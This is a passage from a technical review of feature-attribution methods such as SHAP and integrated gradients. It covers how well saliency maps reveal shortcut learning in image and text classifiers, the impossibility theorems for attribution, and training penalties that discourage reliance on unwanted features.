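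They compared each method's saliency maps with two reference maps. One assigns all the attribution to the background and none to the animal. The other is the same map weighted by the attributions for that background without the animal. They scored the comparisons with the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. Random noise scored about 0.000003. KernelSHAP and expected gradients belong to the SHAP family. Integrated gradients is closely related, but it uses a single baseline image, while expected gradients averages over many.

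| Method | Similarity to the plain background map | Similarity to the weighted background map |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Expected gradients | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can diagnose a background shortcut. This seems right for the two SHAP methods, although KernelSHAP had the lowest weighted score of all 15 methods tested. The weighted scores look better than they should, because a high one mainly shows that the map of the background stays the same when an animal appears in front of it. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 even though its map bore almost no resemblance to the plain background map.

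The researchers then asked whether people would act on such maps. They recruited 54 people to play quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and saliency maps made with methods other than SHAP. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

| Map shown | Median rating, sound model | Median rating, background shortcut | Median rating, model trained on wrong labels |
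|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Most participants who saw the shortcut model said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, the method closest to SHAP here, the median rating was the same for the sound model and the shortcut model.

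People did reject the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they saw wrong predictions. The maps would have helped little. In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared maps of the same image from a model trained with its correct label and a model trained with its wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. A model that uses a shortcut can predict correctly on every image a tester sees, in which case the tester can detect the shortcut only from the maps.

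### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew to look at the background. An engineer inspecting a real model usually doesn't know what the shortcut is, or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three artefacts to a single class of training images: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

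A behavioural test determined which models were faulty. It added an artefact to images that the model did not assign to the artefact's class and measured how often the prediction changed to that class. A model counted as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class.

The study tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but no SHAP method. The table gives the similarity scores for integrated gradients when the artefact was the tag. On the study's scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high.

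| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Sound model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Faulty and sound models, both on an untagged image | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The first row shows that the maps can point to a visible shortcut if the inspector chooses images that contain it. In the second row, for the dog photographs, the map resembled the tag almost as closely when the model did not rely on the tag (0.77) as when it did (0.79). The loose definition of a sound model may partly explain this, since a tag that rarely changes the predicted class can still shift the output a little. Even so, an inspector who saw only the map would have raised a false alarm about a model that passed the behavioural test.

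Adebayo and colleagues take the third row as evidence that the methods fail to reveal an unknown shortcut. That evidence is not clear-cut, because 0.35 is weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps from the two models did differ. But an engineer normally has only one of the two models and can't make that comparison, and an untagged X-ray has no tag for the map to highlight. Reliance on blur was even harder to detect, and all the methods struggled to show it even when the researchers knew what they were looking for.

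The accompanying user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts, but not others. Without any explanation, both groups gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad maps, both groups gave it a 3, so the maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group with a median below 3 had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, a method that tests whether a model uses a concept named in advance.

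Based on these results, Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers to start with a specific suspected artefact, pick images that contain it and compute attributions for the class it would favour. This is a sound way to confirm a suspicion, but engineers still need some other way to form one.

### A shortcut that is missing from the test image

Sometimes a model makes a mistake because a shortcut it learned is absent. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often misclassified the sheep in them as cows. For one such mistake, the researchers applied Grad-CAM, a common saliency method that isn't related to SHAP. It mostly highlighted the sheep and could not highlight the red square, which wasn't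 in the image.

Bacha and George looked for it in the training images instead. Their method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters θ, once for the test image and once for each training image, and compares the directions:

$$S(\text{train},\text{test})=\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L(\text{train}),\,\nabla_\theta L(\text{test})\bigr).$$

A training step that reduces the loss on the training image also reduces it on the test image if S is close to 1, but increases it if S is negative. The method then calculates how S would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, which gives a saliency map of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps were brightest on the square.

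The researchers also tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In an influential training image, they kept the 10% of pixels with the highest scores, replaced the rest with the dataset's average and then took one training step. Over 1,000 pairs of images, the loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. This supports the method more than the sheep example does, where the researchers already knew about the square.

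SHAP could do better than Grad-CAM here, depending on the background data. Suppose the square adds 0.6 to the score for "sheep" regardless of the rest of the image, and half the background images have it. The corner of a test image without the square then gets a SHAP value of 0.6 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.3. If no background image has the square, the value is 0. So if some background images have the square, the map would mark the corner as evidence against "sheep", but the inspector would see only ordinary grass there and would have to guess what was missing. Attribution to training images shows the square itself and identifies the images that need fixing.

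### What the impossibility theorems prove

These experiments test particular methods on particular faults, while *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what anyone can infer from an attribution. Its results cover every method that has both local accuracy and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties with the independent treatment of unknown features, but the conditional treatment lacks linearity because it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

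Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a small change in the brightness of a side marker would change a model's score for COVID-19. Brightness x runs from 0 to 1, and all values are equally common in the background data. In the image under inspection, x = 0.8. For simplicity, let the score depend on nothing else. The SHAP value is then the score at 0.8 minus the average score. Here are three models:

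| How the score depends on brightness | Score at 0.8 | Average score | SHAP value | Effect of making the marker 0.01 brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to x | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.01 |
| Rises from 0 to 0.8 at x = 0.75, then stays flat | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.75, then falls to 0 at x = 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.04 |

The SHAP value is 0.3 in every row, so the inspector cannot tell from it whether a brighter marker would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The models behave differently near 0.8, but their differences elsewhere keep the average at 0.5.

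Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any local behaviour and any attribution, under two conditions. The background data must include some values outside the small range the inspector cares about. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and vary freely outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

The main theorem applies to any rule that an inspector might use to turn attributions into verdicts, such as "flag the feature if its SHAP value is above 0.1". The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of flagging the feature in any model that relies on it. Its specificity is its lowest chance of clearing the feature in any model that does not. Under the two conditions,

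$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, which already meets this limit. A rule that catches every model that relies on the feature must have a specificity of zero, so it always flags at least one model that does not rely on the feature.

This result concerns the worst case, and the bad models might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing when used to predict whether the output would change much, or in which direction.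 On simple tabular data, plain gradients and LIME could do better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the features were single pixels, whose effects are much harder to predict than the effect of a whole side marker.

The theorems leave a good deal untouched. If the model is linear, an inspector can divide a feature's SHAP value by its distance from the average and recover the effect of any change, unless that distance is zero. The theorems also do not apply when the question covers the full range of the background data. An inspector who asks how the score would change on average if typical markers replaced this one gets exactly the right answer from SHAP in the example above, namely a fall of 0.3. That is closer to what DeGrave and colleagues wanted to know about side markers. (With several features that interact, the SHAP value mixes this answer with others.)

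The theorems still allow an inspector to test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues found the true answer in their experiments by making 20 copies of an example, changing one feature by a different amount in each, and running the model on all of them. They recommend this kind of repeated query once the inspector has a definite question. The marker swap in the COVID-19 study was the same kind of test. Attributions may still help the inspector choose which of many features to test, although the experiments give reason to doubt even that when the features are pixels and the changes are small.

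### From finding a fault to acting on it

Even if the attributions are accurate, an inspector still has to look at the right images. If a hospital tag appears in 2% of X-rays, someone who checks 20 at random has a 67% chance of never seeing it, and needs to check about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a 2021 article by the Allen School, the computer science school where the COVID-19 researchers worked, Janizek similarly says that a network can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many.

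As with the lender's postcode, the inspector cannot tell from a SHAP value whether the model is wrong to use a feature. In the same article, DeGrave gives the example of a network that raises the probability of COVID-19 because a patient appears elderly. The association may be real, and DeGrave calls such a shortcut "not wrong per se". But a doctor would expect the result to reflect signs of disease in the lungs, and a doctor who has already taken age into account would count it twice by relying on the result. Somebody who knows how the hospital will use the model has to decide whether the shortcut is acceptable, and two hospitals could reasonably disagree.

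The highlighted feature is also often not the cause of the problem. Side markers stood out in the COVID-19 maps because the positive and negative images came from different sources. If developers painted over every marker and retrained, the network could still use the image borders or the position of the shoulders. A standard remedy is to penalise a network for learning anything that identifies an image's source. DeGrave and colleagues explain that this fails here because every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. Anything that identifies the disease therefore also identifies the source, so the penalty would discourage the network from learning the real signs of COVID-19 too.

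DeGrave and colleagues produced strong evidence of a fault, but finding it did not change the network, and the only new training data they tried left the gap in place. A hospital that had read their paper would have known not to trust the network but would still have lacked one that worked.

In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) defend detection as a goal in its own right. They argue that researchers have put too much effort into explanations that reassure users and too little into explanations that help developers question their models. They also object to treating user studies as the final test of a method, since a tool for specialists does not have to make sense to everyone. This is a fair objection to part of the evidence above, because the participants in the two user studies were not radiologists or full-time model auditors and had neither the time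 nor the tools to follow up a suspicion. Still, about half of the 200 people in the second study had trained a model themselves, so the result is harder to dismiss as a failure of laypeople.

Detection can be enough for deciding whether to release a model, because a company can withhold a classifier without knowing how to repair it. In the first user study, the median rating with plain gradient maps was 4 for the sound model and 2 for the shortcut model, so a company that required at least a 4 would not have sold the shortcut model. The COVID-19 networks are a weaker example. Their failure on the Spanish X-rays was already a sufficient reason to withhold them, and DeGrave thought that clinical use was rare or nonexistent because hospitals mostly relied on laboratory tests. At least one of the published models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it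 to treat patients. Attributions matter more for a release decision when the shortcut also works at the new hospital, because the accuracy figures then don't reveal it.

Biecek and Samek also suggest using explanations to choose between equally accurate models. A hospital, for example, has good reason to prefer a network that relies on the lungs over one that relies on the corners of the image. Choosing by saliency map alone is risky because of the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. It would be safer to use the maps to list suspicious regions, swap those regions between images and choose the network whose output changes less.

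The most useful response to a detected shortcut may be to collect different data. DeGrave and colleagues recommend gathering and processing X-rays the way the hospital will when it uses the model, and training networks to grade the visible signs of disease instead of predicting a test result. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that more images of the same kind may not help, and offers software that screens large collections before training and picks out images for people to review.

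*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to check a dataset for shortcuts without saliency maps. A "detective" is a classifier that responds to one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If it can tell the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. This method revealed differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. An inspector would struggle to find these shortcuts on a heat map because sharpness and contrast, like the blur in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, do not belong to any single object. But each detective can detect only the shortcut it was built for, so someone has to suspect a shortcut before testing for it.

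## Adding attributions to the training loss

An ordinary training loss rewards correct predictions, however the network arrives at them. When a side marker and a patch of diseased lung both predict COVID-19, training has no reason to prefer the lung. Developers who know that the marker is a shortcut can supply a reason by adding an *attribution penalty*, a term that grows when the attributions have an unwanted pattern. Training then looks for the parameters θ that minimise

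$$\mathcal L(\theta;X,y)+\lambda\,\Omega\bigl(\Phi(\theta,X)\bigr).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the data X with labels y. Φ(θ,X) is the attributions for the training examples, Ω turns them into a single number, and λ sets that number's weight. Both Φ and Ω should be differentiable, because training a neural network uses the gradient of the whole expression.

In the earlier lender example, all applicants have P = I, so the scores 0.2 + 0.6I and 0.2 + 0.6P fit equally well. If Ω is the squared slope of the score with respect to the postcode, it equals 0 for the first score and 0.36 for the second, so even a small λ is enough for training to produce the first score. The correction doesn't reduce accuracy here because income can fully replace the postcode. If income predicted repayment less well, the correction would reduce accuracy somewhat.

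### Penalising a feature that someone has marked

The first penalty of this kind came from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They did not use SHAP. Their attribution was the input gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. For example n, feature j and class k, they minimised

$$-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,j}\Bigl(A_{nj}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nj}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

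The first term penalises wrong answers, and the last penalises large parameters. The middle term penalises gradients for features that a person has marked as irrelevant to that example. A is 1 for those features and 0 elsewhere. Ross and colleagues penalised only irrelevant features because a relevant feature can rightly have a small gradient, for instance when the model is already confident. They usually set λ₁ to 1,000, which made the first two terms similar in size.

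A lender could delete the postcode column. Deleting a shortcut from images is harder, because it may sit in a different place in each image, and the same pixels may matter in one image but not in another. Ross and colleagues also preferred a penalty to deletion because people's marks can be imprecise.

The researchers tried the penalty on tiny coloured images that could be classified equally well by either of two rules: the four corner pixels matched, or three pixels in the top row all differed. The network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. They had to mark the corners in about 5% of the training images, or in only 50 images (0.2%) if every training batch included some of them.

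Another test added a small grey square to pictures of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without a penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% when there were no squares. In a later experiment with the same setup on pictures of clothing, the penalty raised test accuracy from 48% to 85%, while training accuracy fell from 97% to 89%.

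That later experiment comes from Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, who also corrected a fault they had found in real data. They wanted a network to recognise sugar beet leaves infected with a fungus. Their 2,410 hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph, showed small discs of leaf lying on agar, a nutrient gel. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on healthy and infected leaves, was 99%, which was suspicious because only about half of the infected leaves had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on the agar to classify leaves as infected. The agar reflected light differently under infected leaves.

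A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network from the same starting parameters. They applied Ross and colleagues' penalty to the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses, instead of to the pixels. This study did not use SHAP either. To test the result, the researchers replaced the background of the test images with a uniform value.

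| Background of the test images | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the non-leaf regions | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole training images | 50% | 82% |

In the last row, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing. This is a good behavioural test because it changes the suspect feature and measures the predictions. The penalty clearly made the network depend less on the background, but the corrected network still lost 8 to 13 percentage points when the background changed. It may have kept using the agar a little, or the artificial backgrounds may have disrupted its predictions in some other way.

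The same correction failed on ordinary colour versions of the images. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 but could not make a network trained on these images ignore the background in every run. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range. Colour images lack these wavelengths, and a penalty that steers a network away from the agar cannot supply the missing information about the leaf.

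*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) addresses a shortcut in photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers found the patches automatically by colour and penalised the importance of those pixels. They measured importance with contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the part due to a chosen group of pixels and the rest.

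| Training method | AUROC on test images without patches |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 |
| No penalty, patched images left out of training | 0.88 |
| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 0.75 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 |

The new penalty barely beat simply leaving out the patched images. Ross and colleagues' penalty made the results worse, although Rieger and colleagues had too little computer memory to tune it properly. None of these figures measures the most dangerous error, calling a malignant lesion benign because it has a patch next to it. No malignant lesion in the dataset has a patch, so testing for that error would mean pasting patches onto images of malignant lesions.

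Other researchers have since proposed many variants. In text, the marked features can be words that name a group of people, and in a table they can be a protected attribute such as sex. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a comparison of several variants, none was best on every test. It also points out that few datasets come with marks on irrelevant pixels or words. Marking takes much less work if people mark only the faults that a trained model displays, as the biologist did.

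### From integrated gradients to expected gradients

A gradient describes only what happens close to the current input. Suppose a model's output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A gradient penalty would therefore be zero at x = 2, as if the model did not use the feature.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, therefore penalised a different kind of attribution. (They call the penalties attribution priors, because adding one amounts to assuming in advance which attributions are likely.) They started from integrated gradients, which compares an input x with a reference input x′. Moving in a straight line from x′ to x changes the output by

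$$f(x)-f(x')=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

This is the chain rule integrated along the line. Each term of the sum is the integrated gradient of one feature, so the attributions add up to the change in output. In the example above, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in output.

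The result depends on the reference. Many people use a black image, but then a black pixel never differs from the reference and always gets an attribution of zero. Erion and colleagues average over references drawn from the training data D instead:

$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

These are expected gradients, the method behind GradientSHAP. They add up to the model's output minus its average output, just as SHAP values do. For the first loan score, 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.2P + 0.2IP, and an applicant with I = P = 1, the four possible references give:

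| Reference applicant | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| I = 0, P = 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| I = 0, P = 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| I = 1, P = 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| I = 1, P = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.175 |

The averages equal the SHAP values that treat unknown features as independent whenever the score is linear in each feature separately. For other functions, such as the earlier cube, the two can differ. Expected gradients did better than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 synthetic-data benchmarks that measure how well a method finds the features a model uses.

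### One training step

In Erion and colleagues' experiment with small photographs, a training step went as follows:

1. The software draws 128 training images, runs them through the network and computes the ordinary loss.
2. It pairs each image with another one from the same batch, which serves as the reference, and picks a random point on the line between the two.
3. It runs these mixed images through the network and computes the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Multiplying the slope by the difference between image and reference gives a rough attribution.
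4. It computes the penalty from these attributions, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the loss.
5. It differentiates the total with respect to the network's parameters and adjusts them slightly. The penalty already contains slopes, so this step requires slopes of slopes.

For images, the software also divides each attribution map by its standard deviation before step 4. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its attributions, without changing any prediction.

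A single reference gives a poor explanation of a single decision. In the loan example, it gives income an attribution of 0 half the time and between 0.3 and 0.5 otherwise, when the right value is 0.225. But the estimate is right on average, and training consists of thousands of small steps, so the errors partly cancel. The ordinary loss works the same way, since each step estimates it from one batch. Over a full pass through the data, every training image also serves as a reference.

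The errors do not cancel completely, because a penalty is usually not a linear function of the attributions. Suppose the penalty is the square of income's attribution. The square of the right value is 0.051, but the squares of the single-reference estimates average 0.103. The difference does little harm when developers want the attribution to be zero, because a model that ignores income has a penalty of zero whether the attribution is exact or estimated from one reference. It matters more when the penalty compares features with each other. Erion and colleagues used one reference per image in their image experiments, but ten in the drug experiment and 100 in the mortality experiment.

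### Penalties on the pattern of attributions

The penalties in these three experiments encouraged attributions that were smooth, similar for related features, or concentrated on a few features, but none of the experiments marked a feature as irrelevant.

For images, the penalty was the total difference between the attributions of neighbouring pixels:

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}\bigl|\phi^{\ell}_{i+1,j}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\bigr|+\bigl|\phi^{\ell}_{i,j+1}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\bigr|,$$

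where ℓ is the image and i and j give the pixel's position. Erion and colleagues trained five networks with the penalty and five without it on CIFAR-10. They then added random noise to the test images. At high noise levels, the networks with the penalty were more than twice as accurate as the others, but on clean images their accuracy was only 0.85, compared with 0.93.

The size of that fall reflects the researchers' choice of λ, which was the value that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. With a limit of 1%, accuracy on clean images was 0.925 instead of 0.930, but robustness improved only slightly, as it did with a penalty on plain gradients. Developers who need robustness to noise might accept the 10% limit, although they should compare this method with simply adding noise to the training images.

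The drug experiment predicted how well each of 145 cancer drugs would work against the tumour cells of 218 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, from the activity of the patients' genes. The researchers kept a fifth of the patients for testing. Their penalty was

$$\Omega_{\text{graph}}=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\bigl(\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j\bigr)^2,$$

where φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute attribution of gene i and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between genes i and j in a database of gene interactions. Genes that work together should then get similar attributions.

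Over ten retrainings of each kind of network, those with the penalty predicted drug response significantly better (p = 0.002). The controls make this the most convincing of the three experiments. A penalty based on a random network of genes gave no significant improvement (p = 0.23), nor did the same amount of extra training without a penalty (p = 0.76) or a penalty on plain gradients. With the penalty, the most important genes also belonged to many more biological pathways, some of them relevant to leukaemia. This is weaker evidence, because the penalty directly rewards spreading credit over related genes.

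In the mortality experiment, the researchers predicted whether people in a US health survey would be alive ten years later. They had data on 13,000 people but trained on only 100 at a time, as if data were scarce, and repeated this 200 times with different samples. The penalty used the Gini coefficient G, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

$$\Omega_{\text{sparse}}=-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j|}{d\,\sum_i\bar\phi_i}=-2G .$$

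For the first loan score, the average absolute attributions were 0.200 and 0.150, so G is 0.07. G would be 0.5 if income received all the attribution. Minimising the penalty therefore concentrates the attributions on a few features.

The networks trained this way had a higher average AUROC than networks with standard penalties on their parameters (p < 0.0001 for each comparison), and they relied on fewer features. The form of the penalty mattered as well as the attribution method, since the networks did significantly worse when the researchers penalised the total size of the expected gradients instead of using the Gini coefficient.

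All three experiments measured behaviour on new data, and the penalty improved some aspect of it in each. But no one had identified an unwanted behaviour beforehand, so the experiments cannot show that a penalty removed one. Penalties that favour sparse or smooth attributions could also favour a shortcut. A network that diagnoses COVID-19 from the side marker alone has very sparse attributions, and a network that recognises birds by a uniform blue sky can have very smooth ones. Developers who want to correct a known fault need a penalty that targets the specific feature involved, as in the plant-disease study.

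### What the penalty costs

Every reference adds work to every training step. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, timed this on ResNet-50, a common image network. With 32 references, a training step on two images took 1.12 seconds, compared with 0.0086 seconds for their own faster attribution penalty. It took about 130 times as long and used about 3.5 times as much memory. These ratios compare two attribution penalties, so they don't measure the slowdown relative to ordinary training.

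They chose 32 references because expected gradients needed roughly that many to match their method when they repeated the mortality experiment. With fewer references, the models had a lower AUROC. So one reference per step can be enough to change a network, as in the image experiments, but it does not always give the full benefit of the penalty.

The faster method changes the network instead of the estimate. Each layer of a neural network normally adds a constant, called a bias, to its outputs. Hesse and colleagues removed these constants. In many common networks, multiplying the input by a positive number α then multiplies the output by the same number:

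$$F(\alpha x)=\alpha F(x).$$

The slope is therefore the same at every point on the line from zero to x. The integral in integrated gradients reduces to that one slope, and the attribution of feature i is simply

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The software can compute this exactly from a single gradient. Removing the constants lowered accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five predictions fell from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50 and from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16, an older network.

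This method again uses a fixed reference, this time always zero. A feature whose value is zero therefore gets an attribution of zero, however the model uses it. If a lender codes the unfavoured postcode as 0, the penalty never applies to applicants who live there. It can still discourage use of the postcode through applicants coded as 1, but developers should check a feature's coding before penalising it.

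Rieger and colleagues had left expected gradients out of the skin-lesion comparison, describing it as too slow and memory-intensive. Erion and colleagues, who developed the method, also dispute this. When they ran expected gradients and contextual decomposition on the same images and trained the whole network, expected gradients was faster and used less memory. Contextual decomposition had seemed efficient because its developers trained only the last layers and computed everything else in advance. It can still be the more efficient choice when developers want to penalise one region per image and retrain only part of a network, but it is impractical for penalties that need a separate attribution for every pixel.

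### SHAP-guided regularisation

The methods so far penalise gradients or relatives of SHAP values. Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, penalises SHAP values themselves, computed with TreeSHAP for LightGBM, a widely used program for building ensembles of decision trees. The loss is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{entropy}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{stability}},$$

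$$L_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\hat p_{ij}\ln\hat p_{ij},$$

$$L_{\text{stability}}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)M}\sum_{i\neq i'}\sum_{j}|\phi_{ij}-\phi_{i'j}|.$$

Here N is the number of examples, M the number of features and φᵢⱼ the SHAP value of feature j for example i. The share p̂ᵢⱼ is the absolute value of φᵢⱼ divided by the sum of the absolute SHAP values for example i. The entropy term is zero when one feature has the entire share and largest when all features have equal shares. The stability term is the average difference between the SHAP values of two examples.

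Saadallah describes the stability term as comparing similar examples, but the formula includes all pairs. Reducing the term to zero would require every applicant to have the same SHAP values. A feature's SHAP values average zero over the population, so they would all have to be zero, and the model would give everyone the same score. A small λ₂ avoids this, but the term still pushes the model towards more uniform scores.

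The experiments covered five regression and five classification datasets, with these combined results:

| Measure | LightGBM | LightGBM with SHAP penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Regression error (RMSE, lower is better) | 11.78 | 11.45 |
| Entropy, regression | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Stability, regression (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AUROC, classification | 0.9592 | 0.9641 |
| Entropy, classification | 1.8261 | 1.6542 |
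| Stability, classification (higher is better) | 0.8647 | 0.8604 |

The attributions became more concentrated, as intended, but their stability fell slightly even though one of the two penalties was supposed to raise it. The gains in accuracy are small, and the regression error is hard to interpret because it combines datasets with different units, such as house prices and sound levels. It is also unclear how the penalties influence training, because decision trees have no smooth parameters through which to differentiate a SHAP value, and the paper does not explain how the penalty affects the choice of the next tree. None of the ten datasets had a known shortcut, so the results do not show whether the method can correct one.

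### Attribution targets for small language models

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) addresses a more specific fault in models that classify short messages by what the writer wants. A model that relies on keywords shared by different kinds of request, such as "alarm", confuses requests to check an alarm with requests to set one.

The method takes its target attributions from three sources. LIME estimates which words matter to a larger language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A new method called CAP does something similar, but also shows the larger model the full list of possible labels, which should draw out the words that separate similar requests. The third source is integrated gradients from an ordinarily trained copy of the small model, RoBERTa-Base. Training then minimises

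$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}+\beta\,\lVert a^{p}-a^{s}\rVert^2,$$

where the first term is the ordinary classification loss, aᵖ holds the combined target attributions, and aˢ holds the small model's own integrated gradients. SHAP appears only in a preliminary analysis. Its attributions had a correlation of 0.8 with LIME's, and both methods favoured words closely tied to the correct label. LIME's top words also overlapped between the classes that the model tended to confuse.

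To test for reliance on keywords, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite test messages by adding or swapping in keywords from a similar class. The table gives accuracy on Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, after training on all the data.

| Source of target attributions | Original messages | Rewritten messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.63% | 70.29% |
| LIME | 92.82% | 75.85% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.02% | 77.91% |
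| CAP | 93.41% | 78.20% |
| All three combined | 93.51% | 84.97% |

Accuracy on the rewritten messages rose by almost 15 percentage points, and accuracy on the original ones did not fall. With only five training examples per class, the gain on rewritten messages was 3 to 8 points across three datasets. These experiments come much closer to testing a specific unwanted behaviour than the smoothness and sparsity experiments did.

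The test somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers used CAP to choose the keywords for the rewritten messages. That can't explain the whole gain, since LIME and integrated gradients also helped on their own. A more serious problem is that swapping a keyword can change what a message means. If "set" becomes "check" in a request about an alarm, the original label may no longer be correct, and a model that correctly changes its answer would then be marked wrong. Messages with added keywords have this problem less often, so separate results for the two kinds of rewriting would better measure how much the models stopped relying on keywords.

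## Toxic-comment classifiers that reacted to identity words

A classifier that relies on single words does more harm when those words name groups of people. Websites use classifiers to find toxic comments, which are rude or unreasonable comments that could drive others out of a discussion. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early versions of one such classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

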